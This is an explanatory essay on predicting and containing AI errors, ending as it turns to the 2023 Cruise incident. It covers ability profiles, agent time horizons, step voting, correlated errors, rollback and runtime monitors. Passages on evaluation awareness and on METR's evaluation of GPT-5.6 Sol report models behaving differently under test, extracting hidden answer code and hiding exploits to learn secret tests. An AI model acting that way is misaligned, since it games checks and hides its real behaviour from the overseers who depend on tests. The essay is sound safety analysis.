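Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replace people's impressions of difficulty with ratings of what a task requires. Their method, ADeLe, covers 18 demands: eleven mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five areas of knowledge, how unusual the question is, and how much material it contains.

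A language model follows written instructions to rate each question on these scales from 0 to 5 or above. In one puzzle, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers then tested 15 models on 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. To calculate a probability of success, the researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each model, using the 18 ratings and one more for how hard the answer is to guess.

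*Nature* published the work on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The March 2025 preprint gives the following averages, weighted towards the more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | Discrimination | Average gap between predicted and actual success |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
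| Tasks absent from the predictor's training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks absent from its training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Even a score of 0.75 is much better than using the model's average accuracy, which scores 0.5 because it gives every question the same chance of success. A language model that the researchers trained to predict success from the question text scored 0.69 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

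The drop is larger than average for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The predictor for OpenAI's o1 scored 0.85 on familiar tasks but 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while the one for the older GPT-4o scored 0.88 and 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think this is largely because their collection has too few very hard questions, so the predictors had few examples of the best models failing. If so, harder questions would help, but developers would have to keep adding them as models improve.

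Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, claims about 88 percent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. The closest figure in the preprint is GPT-4o's discrimination score of 0.88, which is for familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. A predictor can have high accuracy without identifying any failures. Because o1 answered 84 percent of the questions correctly, a predictor that always forecast success for o1 would be 84 percent accurate.

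The method makes its forecast before the model attempts a task, so a company can send the task to a person or a better model instead. But the scales do not cover images or robotics, and few of the questions require an agent to act. The forecast also leaves out how much harm a failure would do.

### Predictability for people nearby

Confidence ratings and ability profiles help whoever operates a system, but not a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, who has to judge from its movements what it will do. ISO 26262 has no measure of how well a pedestrian can do this, and its controllability classes assume a driver, which a fully driverless car does not have.

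In June 2026, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed adding two measures to controllability. Transferability is the car's ability to switch to a fallback system and reach a safe state in time. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the car's behaviour from its motion, its signals and the surroundings before they have to commit to their own response. This includes a condition on timing:

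time when the car's intention becomes clear ≤ time when the road user must commit − time needed to respond.

If a pedestrian has three seconds to decide whether to cross and needs one and a half seconds to respond, the car must show within the first one and a half seconds that it is going to stop. Stopping later might still avoid a collision, but the pedestrian would have had to guess whether the car would stop.

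The proposal grades how closely the car's motion fits what people expect in that situation, how clearly the car shows where it is going, whether its signals match its movements, and how often it brakes or swerves for no apparent reason. The worst of the four grades sets the predictability class, from P0 (best) to P3. Hard braking for a pedestrian who was hidden behind a van does not count against the car, because the braking has an explanation.

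The classes for transferability also run from 0 (best) to 3, and the two combine as

controllability = transferability + penalty, up to a maximum of 3,

where the penalty is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A car with a good fallback system, in class 1, would therefore score 3 if other road users could not anticipate it, as if it had no fallback at all.

Shinde and colleagues offer the combined score as supplementary evidence, so it would not change a hazard's official safety level by itself. They also call the penalties illustrative, and ISO has not adopted the proposal. Whatever the weights, they warn, a car trained to score well on these measures may learn to satisfy them without becoming easier for people to anticipate. The finished car's behavior therefore needs to be tested independently.

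### Systematic and random errors

How far anyone can predict an error also depends on whether it repeats. Statisticians divide a system's average squared error into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the true inflow to the reservoir is 100 cubic metres per second, and the authority runs two forecasting models many times on the same data. The first forecasts 120 every time, so its bias is 20, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 400. The second forecasts 80 in half of its runs and 120 in the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance and mean squared error are both 400.

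Averaging four independent runs cuts the second model's error to 100. The first model's error stays at 400 however many runs the authority averages.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the share of language models' errors that is random, which they call error-incoherence. It is 0 for the first forecasting model and 1 for the second. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

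The random share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts had a larger random share even though both halves were about equally accurate. Raising the limit on reasoning had a smaller effect, slightly reducing the random share for every model except Sonnet 4.

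The effect of model size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, random errors made up a smaller share of larger models' errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

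The random share of a model's error can rise even when both its total error and its random error fall. For example, if total error falls from 20 to 4 and the random part falls from 10 to 3, the random share rises from 50 to 75 percent.

Each kind of error calls for different precautions. Once testers find a systematic error, they can reproduce it, and the authority can exclude that type of storm from the controller's operating envelope. Until then, every copy of the model will make the same mistake, and the same people may suffer each time. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal also makes systematic errors, and repeating the question gives no protection against them.

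Random errors are easier to miss in tests. A mistake that occurs in one run out of 100 has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in ten runs. Averaging several answers works well against such errors when an answer has no effect until someone uses it. Averaging o4-mini's answers to difficult science questions reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32. The authority could average forecasts in this way, but not the effects of opening the gates, because each opening releases water.

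Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence supports this for tasks with a clear right answer, on models from 2025 or earlier. They believe their tasks gave the models essentially the right objective. If developers train a model towards the wrong objective, the researchers expect systematic errors to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue that objective more accurately. A dam operator who rewards a controller only for saving water could therefore get one that very consistently lets the river dry out.

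### When conditions change

Predictions of failure are based on past tasks, and new tasks may differ. The fall from 0.84 to 0.75 in the ability-profile study measures this problem, but the benchmarks were fixed and the researchers knew which ones were new. In practice, nobody may notice that the tasks have changed.

Suppose the water company switches to a new source, and customers begin to report a kind of discolouration the agent has never sorted. The agent now makes 100 more errors in every 1,000 reports, and 80 of them have high confidence ratings. The company still passes on the 200 reports with the lowest ratings, so its staff are no busier than before. But the other 800 now contain 96 errors instead of 16, which raises their error rate from 2 to 12 percent.

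The deferred reports would give staff some warning, since errors among them would rise from 84 to 104. Checking a random sample of 50 accepted reports would give a much clearer warning, because staff would expect to find one error before the change and six after it. Shinde and colleagues warn of the same unnoticed decline in their measures for cars. They require a rule for rejecting situations outside the conditions that the measures cover, so that an unfamiliar road does not get a meaningless score.

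### When a model recognises a test

Testers also assume that a system behaves in a test as it will in use. Some language models can distinguish the two, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how carefully it behaves in use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. Discrimination scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model did best.

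Such a score can partly reflect who wrote the records, as well as signs of a test. All the models were more likely to classify a record as real use if a Claude model had written it, so a collection with many Claude conversations could change the ranking. Li and colleagues corrected for some of this effect. Their figures measure how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then behave differently.

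Model outputs seldom mention a suspicion of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its own tests, but treats the number as a lower bound on how often models recognise a test, because a model may do so without writing it down.

The evidence on behaviour is less consistent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models that mention being in a test often behave more safely. But when experiments changed models' awareness of tests, the effects varied in size and direction, and adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Li and colleagues add that a model could behave worse in a test if it treats a simulation as having no consequences.

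If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind will not correct the estimate of how often it fails. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests and never breaks a rule in those, but breaks one in 0.5 percent of the other tests and of real tasks. Testers would measure a rate of 0.1 percent, a fifth of the rate in real tasks, and more tests would only make them more certain of that figure. They would do better to use tests that are harder to recognise. The method of Li and colleagues can help them choose, because it measures how easily models identify each benchmark as a test.

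## Correcting errors before they accumulate

An AI agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 10-step task without a mistake in about 90 percent of attempts, a 100-step task in 37 percent, and a 1,000-step task in about one attempt in 23,000. In general,

chance of no mistake = pⁿ,

where *p* is the chance of getting one step right and *n* is the number of steps. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that nothing corrects them. To finish 1,000 steps nine times out of ten on those terms, an agent could afford only one error in about 9,500 steps. For long tasks it is usually more realistic to accept that some steps will go wrong, and to find and undo the mistakes along the way.

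### Task length and the half-life of an agent

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each agent a 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and an 80 percent horizon defined the same way.

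Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, noticed that a very simple model fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate, which has nothing to do with a hazard in the safety engineer's sense. If it is constant, success decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50 percent horizon as the half-life:

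chance of success = 0.5^(task length / 50 percent horizon).

An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work therefore has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work. Users can also calculate from the formula how much they must shorten a task to get better odds. The last column does this for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of five hours.

| Required success rate | Task length as a share of the 50 percent horizon | Example |
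|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 97 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 26 seconds |

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, that failing any of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would predict 0.4 percent. (Ord gives 6.25 percent, but that is the figure for six hours.) People may be better than agents at repairing their own mistakes, although Ord points out that mixing skilled and less skilled people in one curve would produce a similar pattern.

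Later models fall off faster than the constant rate predicts. METR's figures for two of Anthropic's models show the difference.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon predicted by a constant rate | 80 percent horizon according to METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, on METR's original tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | At least 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |

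The 80 percent horizon is about 0.09 times the 50 percent horizon for Opus 4.5 and at most 0.19 times for Mythos Preview, compared with the predicted 0.32. A user who can accept one failure in five should therefore give Opus 4.5 half-hour tasks, not the hour-and-a-half tasks that the predicted ratio implies. The two rows are not strictly comparable, because METR has since changed its set of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new set, their horizons shifted somewhat, though mostly within the old margins of error.

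METR has had trouble measuring newer models in this way. In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting this as a success lengthens the measured time horizon, although the agent failed under any definition of failure that covers forbidden means. METR (2026) used five tasks for the capability tests in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, whereas it calculates time horizons from more than a hundred. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR measures are getting harder to measure.

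Results from real work show slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's internal data. Naam finds that the length of research task OpenAI's systems completed with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. He suggests that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. This is one writer's reading of one company's data, but his explanation is plausible, and a water authority's work would be less tidy.

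### What the curve can't show

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter:

chance of success = 0.5^((task length / 50 percent horizon)^shape).

A shape of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a shape below 1 means that failures become less frequent as a task goes on. Hamilton found a shape of around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. If two agents have the same 50 percent horizon, the one with the lower shape does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones. Opus 4.5 would reach 99 percent reliability on tasks of about four minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of about 15 seconds if its shape were 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's. Ord notes that the two curves give estimates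 of the 99 percent horizon that differ by a factor of 20, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

The hazard rate may also fall only because some tasks are harder than others, even if no single task becomes safer over time. If half of all tasks carry a 10 percent chance of failure in every hour and the other half carry a 50 percent chance, an agent fails 30 percent of them in the first hour. Most of those failures are on the harder tasks, so the tasks still going in the second hour are easier on average, and only 24 percent fail. In the third hour, 19 percent of those remaining fail.

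Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve alone cannot show whether an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, and proposes testing this with repeated runs. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. Requiring four successes in a row should then shorten the 50 percent horizon by a factor of four. An analysis that Zhao cites found a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4.

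The gap could mean that agents become more likely to fail as they get further into a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. It could also mean that human working time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. On METR's original tasks, Zhao's test rejects a constant or falling failure rate for five leading models, given several assumptions that the data cannot confirm. On the newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao concludes that settling the question would take experiments with the same task at several lengths.

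Zhao reports that in 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. An agent that has failed a task is therefore rather likely to fail it again, so simply starting over is a weak remedy. It works better to correct a mistake during the task, before it spoils the steps that follow.

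### Voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading language models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost every time as the number grew.

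The system made a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call gave the model the overall strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move.

A short argument shows why this works so well. Assume that each vote is right with probability *p* and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that lets the wrong answer win contains *k* more wrong votes than right ones. Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence in which the right answer wins, and this one is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely. Therefore

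chance of choosing the wrong answer = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k).

If each vote is right 99 percent of the time, the odds of a right vote are 99 to 1, so each extra vote in the winning answer's lead makes an error 99 times less likely.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of an error per step | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1 |
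| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

A task a hundred times as long needs a lead of only about one more vote. But each vote has to be right more often than not. If each vote were right only 40 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three would cut the chance of choosing the right answer to 23 percent, because voting makes the more common answer more likely to be chosen.

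The steps also have to be small. If each call produced 1,000 moves instead of one, a model that got 99 percent of moves right would almost never get all 1,000 right. By the paper's cost formula, reaching the same reliability over a million steps would then cost more than 10,000 times as much.

For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, and a lead of three. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The model typically got only about one move in 1,000 wrong, so a lead of three gave the system a 99.9 percent chance of a perfect run. The 34 percent in the table assumes a higher error rate.

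They also discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text). Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate jumped to around 10 percent, apparently because the model had got into a loop of confused reasoning. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. It helped more by removing some of the cases in which two votes on the same move were both wrong.

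### Why the puzzle was so easy to correct

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Everything relevant to the next move fits into a few lines, so each new call to the model can work without a record of earlier moves. The steps are similar in kind and difficulty. Each move has one right answer under the strategy supplied, so software can count votes by checking whether answers match exactly. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the model's error rate in advance and choose *k* accordingly. A wrong vote does not itself move a disk, because the move is made only after voting ends.

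A short computer program can solve the puzzle without any AI, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to test whether models could carry out a known plan, not devise one. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, they also let agents vote on how to divide the problem, and they call the results promising.

The invented reservoir controller has no such list of right answers. Three calls might return gate openings of 40, 42 and 55 centimetres, and someone would have to decide which of these count as the same vote. The next state of the lake also depends on rain, as well as on the controller's decision. The authority could still collect votes before each command, which would remove many random mistakes. But if every call receives the same release schedule, every vote will be to open the gates at six on Saturday morning, and the campsite will still flood.

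### When the voters make the same mistake

The voting formula treats errors as independent, and a small departure from this does a lot of damage. Take three voters that each err 1 percent of the time, with the majority deciding. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong together in about 0.03 percent of cases:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

If all three voters share a tenth of their errors, those shared errors alone produce a wrong majority in 0.1 percent of cases. The remaining independent errors add about 0.02 percent, for a total of 0.12 percent, four times the original figure. Adding voters would reduce only the 0.02 percent, so even a hundred voters would be wrong together in about one in 1,000 cases.

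In the million-step run, the model was much less accurate than usual on a few moves for no apparent reason, and one of them took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail. For such steps, they suggest rewording the prompt or using different models to make the votes less correlated.

Engineers had tried this kind of diversity long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority result. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work with each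 other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated trials before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, the published failure rates imply that about 126 tests would have had more than one failure.

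The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so the students had not copied from each other. They had found the same things difficult. Several programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one programmer forgot the case in which the angle between them is 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made mistakes that others had made.

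Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, mostly with programmers who had little professional experience. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than multiplying failure rates suggests, not that it never works, and they advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence. Some supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, adds that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software.

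Cost used to limit the method, because five versions cost about five times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions again. It therefore matters in practice whether models make more varied mistakes than students.

The evidence so far suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, against a third expected by chance. For another 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten options, the corresponding figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

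Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, tended to agree more on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the three best models on the market may therefore get less diversity than expected, even if each comes from a different company. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, because a well-written wrong option can attract any reader who does not know the answer. Shared errors affect a vote in the same way whatever their cause. However, these percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so two very accurate models may still be wrong together less often than two poor ones.

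Two versions of a program can also be compared without a vote. Knight and Leveson report that two separately written programs controlled the wing flaps and slats on the Airbus A310, and that the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. The crew could fly and land safely without it. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. This method doesn't assume that the majority is right, but it needs a harmless fallback state and still misses errors that both programs make.

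### When a model can correct itself

The simplest form of correction is to ask a model to review its own work. This can increase the number of errors, because the model may also change correct answers. For example, a water company's agent might sort 900 reports correctly and 100 wrongly. If its review fixes 60 of the errors but changes 45 correct answers to wrong ones, 85 errors remain. If the review fixes only 40 and still spoils 45, the total rises to 105.

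Agents seem to have become better at correcting their own errors. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But in its software tasks, an agent can often see when something has gone wrong. For example, a program that crashes produces an error message, which the agent can use when it tries again.

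Self-correction is most promising when the second attempt differs from the first. A random slip may not recur, so a fresh attempt can expose it, as it did in the million-step puzzle. New information from outside, such as a failed test or a river gauge reading that contradicts the forecast, can reveal a mistake that the model would otherwise repeat. Meyerson and colleagues note that models become less reliable as they have more material to process, so starting again without the earlier conversation may also help.

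A review without new information is least effective at catching misunderstandings. If an agent has misread the refund rules, it will probably apply the same reading when it checks its work. Having another model check the work only partly solves this. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It did so because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The judges also underrated more accurate models by marking down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong, so a weak judge can make a strong agent's work worse.

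An agent needs an outside check when it is likely to repeat an error, or when the error would do serious damage before anyone noticed. The check can be simple. A program can reject a gate command that would raise the river too fast, without analyzing why the agent issued it, just as the software in the puzzle discarded overlong answers without interpreting them.

The agent must also be unable to tamper with the check. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in some intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. An agent that can read or alter the tests may change its work until it passes them without solving the problem, and the authority would see a record with no errors.

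### Recovery

A check does not have to prevent every error if the system can return to a saved state from before the error. Programmers call this state a checkpoint and returning to it a rollback.

Regular checks can make an agent much more reliable. Consider the 100-step task that an agent finishes without a mistake in 37 percent of attempts. Suppose software checks the work after every ten steps, finds nine out of ten faulty blocks, and makes the agent repeat them from the last checkpoint. If the agent's errors are random and the check never rejects good work, the chance of a correct result rises to 90 percent, and the agent needs only about nine extra steps on average. With a perfect check, the agent would always succeed eventually, taking about 111 steps on average.

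A systematic error would recur on every attempt, so retries need a limit. After two failed attempts, the agent could stop and call a person.

How much harm an undetected error does depends partly on how long it lasts:

time in error = time to detect + time to restore.

A frozen gauge might give the reservoir controller outdated readings for six hours before anyone notices, and an engineer might then need half an hour to switch to another gauge. Halving the detection time would save three hours, while halving the repair time would save 15 minutes. If an alarm already reported the frozen gauge within a minute, faster repair would matter more than faster detection.

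Rollback restores only what the system has saved. An agent that deletes customer records can recover them from a backup, but if it has also sent 500 customers a wrong bill, restoring the database does not recall the bills. Recovery is harder when agents keep permissions, passwords and task lists between sessions. Pan and colleagues want each stored item to carry a record of where it came from, what authority it gives and whether it can be recovered. Otherwise an operator may restore the database but leave the agent with the mistaken instruction that caused the damage.

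### Learning from failures

Repairing the damage does not prevent a failure from recurring, so reliability engineers use a loop called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). Staff report each failure, investigators look for its cause, engineers fix the cause, and everyone checks whether the failure returns.

At the reservoir, the loop might start when the internal check blocks a dangerous gate command one night. The duty engineer records the command, the gauge readings and the software version. Investigators find that a data link froze and repeated an old lake level. Deleting the command would have fixed the problem only for that night, because the controller would still accept old readings. Engineers therefore change the controller to reject readings more than ten minutes old, then replay the night's data to confirm that it no longer proposes the command.

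The repair can also introduce a new failure. If heavy snow delays genuine readings by 12 minutes, the repaired controller will reject them and shut down, perhaps just as the lake is filling. The repaired controller is also a new version, so the authority needs fresh evidence for it. Pan and colleagues treat retraining a model, revising a policy and tightening a permission in AI systems as repairs of this kind. When a system changes itself in response to experience, they count every change it keeps as a new version that needs fresh evidence. They want someone independent to verify important changes and a person to confirm them.

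The loop also has to record how many decisions the controller makes. If the old controller made 12 dangerous proposals in 6,000 decisions and the new one has made two in 1,000, the number of dangerous proposals has fallen sharply, but the rate is still one in 500. A manager who saw only the monthly count might think the repair had worked.

With this kind of loop, the authority learns from failures that have already happened. That is acceptable for wrong bills and leaking seals, but not for a death or the loss of a fish species whose last population lives in the river. To prevent such harms, the authority has to check commands before the gates move, keep barriers outside the model for errors the checks miss, and investigate near misses, such as the command that the internal check blocked at three in the morning.

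## Protecting people and surroundings from the errors that remain

Some dangerous commands will still reach the gates of the hypothetical reservoir, however well the water authority corrects its controller. Protection layers outside the controller then have to keep the water away from people. The table lists these layers in the order an error would reach them.

| Barrier | What it senses | What it does | How it can fail |
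|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on reach | Nothing, because engineers set it in advance | Keeps the controller from operating the large outlet at the bottom of the dam | Someone connects the outlet for a repair and forgets to disconnect it |
| Independent monitor | How fast the lake is falling | Disconnects the controller if the lake falls too fast | The gauge freezes and shows a steady lake |
| Limit on actions | Gate position and lake level | Slows the gates so that the river rises gradually | It uses a wrong lake level and allows too much speed |
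| Fallback state | Loss of the controller's signal | Returns the gates to a small opening | A gate jams |
| Human intervention | An alarm from a river gauge below the dam, and cameras | An operator closes the gates by hand | The operator takes the alarm for a false one |
| Emergency response | A siren and telephone calls | Campers leave and rescuers arrive | Campers don't know what the siren means |

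Limiting what the controller can operate is the simplest of these barriers because it works without detecting an error. If the controller has no connection to the bottom outlet, it can't open the outlet in response to a bad forecast. But the controller has to move the ordinary gates to do its job, so the authority needs other barriers for those.

### How much risk the barriers remove

The controller issues 0.1 dangerous commands a year, and the authority tolerates 0.00001 fatal floods a year. Suppose that the gate-speed limiter and the level monitor each fail once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the barrier has to act. The monitor's figure covers everything from the gauge to the movement of the gates. The operator misses one alarm in ten. If these failures are independent,

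0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 floods a year,

which is a tenth of the limit. Without the operator, the two automatic barriers would only just meet it.

The result depends heavily on independence. The limiter needs the lake level because a fuller lake pushes more water through the same opening, and the monitor needs it to see how fast the lake is falling. If both use the same gauge, one frozen reading disables both. Suppose that they therefore fail together once in 500 demands. Then

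0.1 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.00002 floods a year,

which is twice the limit. A better limiter would hardly help, but a second gauge would.

Sharing that gauge with the controller too would be much worse. Stale level readings cause a fifth of the dangerous commands, or 0.02 a year. Each time, the frozen reading that caused the command would also hide the falling lake from the limiter and the monitor. Only the operator would be left to catch the error, and the flood rate from this cause alone would be 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year, 200 times the limit. For this reason, chemical plants give their emergency shutdown systems their own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the ordinary controls.

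A barrier that seldom acts can also be broken for months before anyone notices. If it breaks at a constant rate and staff test and repair it at regular intervals,

chance of failing on demand ≈ failures per year × years between tests / 2.

A monitor that breaks once in 50 years on average and is tested yearly will fail once in every 100 times it is needed. With monthly tests, it will fail about once in 1,200. Testing the monitor's wiring finds broken parts, but it would not reveal that the threshold is wrong.

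The scheduled Saturday release would also trigger these barriers, because they respond to the water regardless of why it was released. But ten releases in a summer would mean ten demands a year, which would bring the flood rate to 0.0001, ten times the limit. Staff might also switch the monitor off if it blocked their schedule every week.

### Monitors for failures that raise no alarm

A learned model can produce a confident, wrong output without crashing or showing an error message. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, call this a silent failure. Their Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME) uses a small, separate program to check the model's inputs and outputs against written rules while the system runs. This program does not examine the model's internal calculations.

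A rule such as "detect pedestrians reliably" is too vague for a program to check. The rule in their test covered any object that the model classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. The model's confidence in the detection had to exceed 0.8 in at least 90 percent of camera frames while the object stayed in that area. Engineers write these rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities must behave over time, and software turns them into a monitor. One common pattern is

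whenever C happens, R must follow within a set time.

At the reservoir, C could be the lake falling by more than two centimetres in ten minutes, and R could be the gates starting to close, with a time limit of one minute.

Yang and Wang tested their monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In another 100, they added rain, fog, glare or objects that partly hid the pedestrians. The detector failed silently in 31 of these, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In one case, low sun overwhelmed the camera for about a second and a half, and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

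In the two missed cases, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, a mistake the rule did not cover. Yang and Wang propose another rule, that the model must never label a real pedestrian as a statue, but only the simulator records which objects are real pedestrians. A car on the road would need a second source of information, such as a heat sensor, which could also be wrong. A monitor that receives only the model's outputs has the same difficulty with a pedestrian the model never detects.

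A monitor that misses two cases in 31 is a much weaker barrier than one that misses one in 100, but it could still be worth having. At the reservoir, it would give a flood rate of about 0.0000065 a year, which is within the limit, as long as its misses were independent of the limiter's. However, the test covered only one model and one type of rule, and it counted alarms rather than avoided collisions. Yang and Wang also calculate that the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6 percent of ordinary runs, or about one in 28. If a car braked hard on a clear road that often, the braking itself would be dangerous.

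### A fallback that caused an injury

An alarm helps only if the system then moves to a safer state. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Cruise driverless taxi began its fallback manoeuvre while an injured woman was underneath it.

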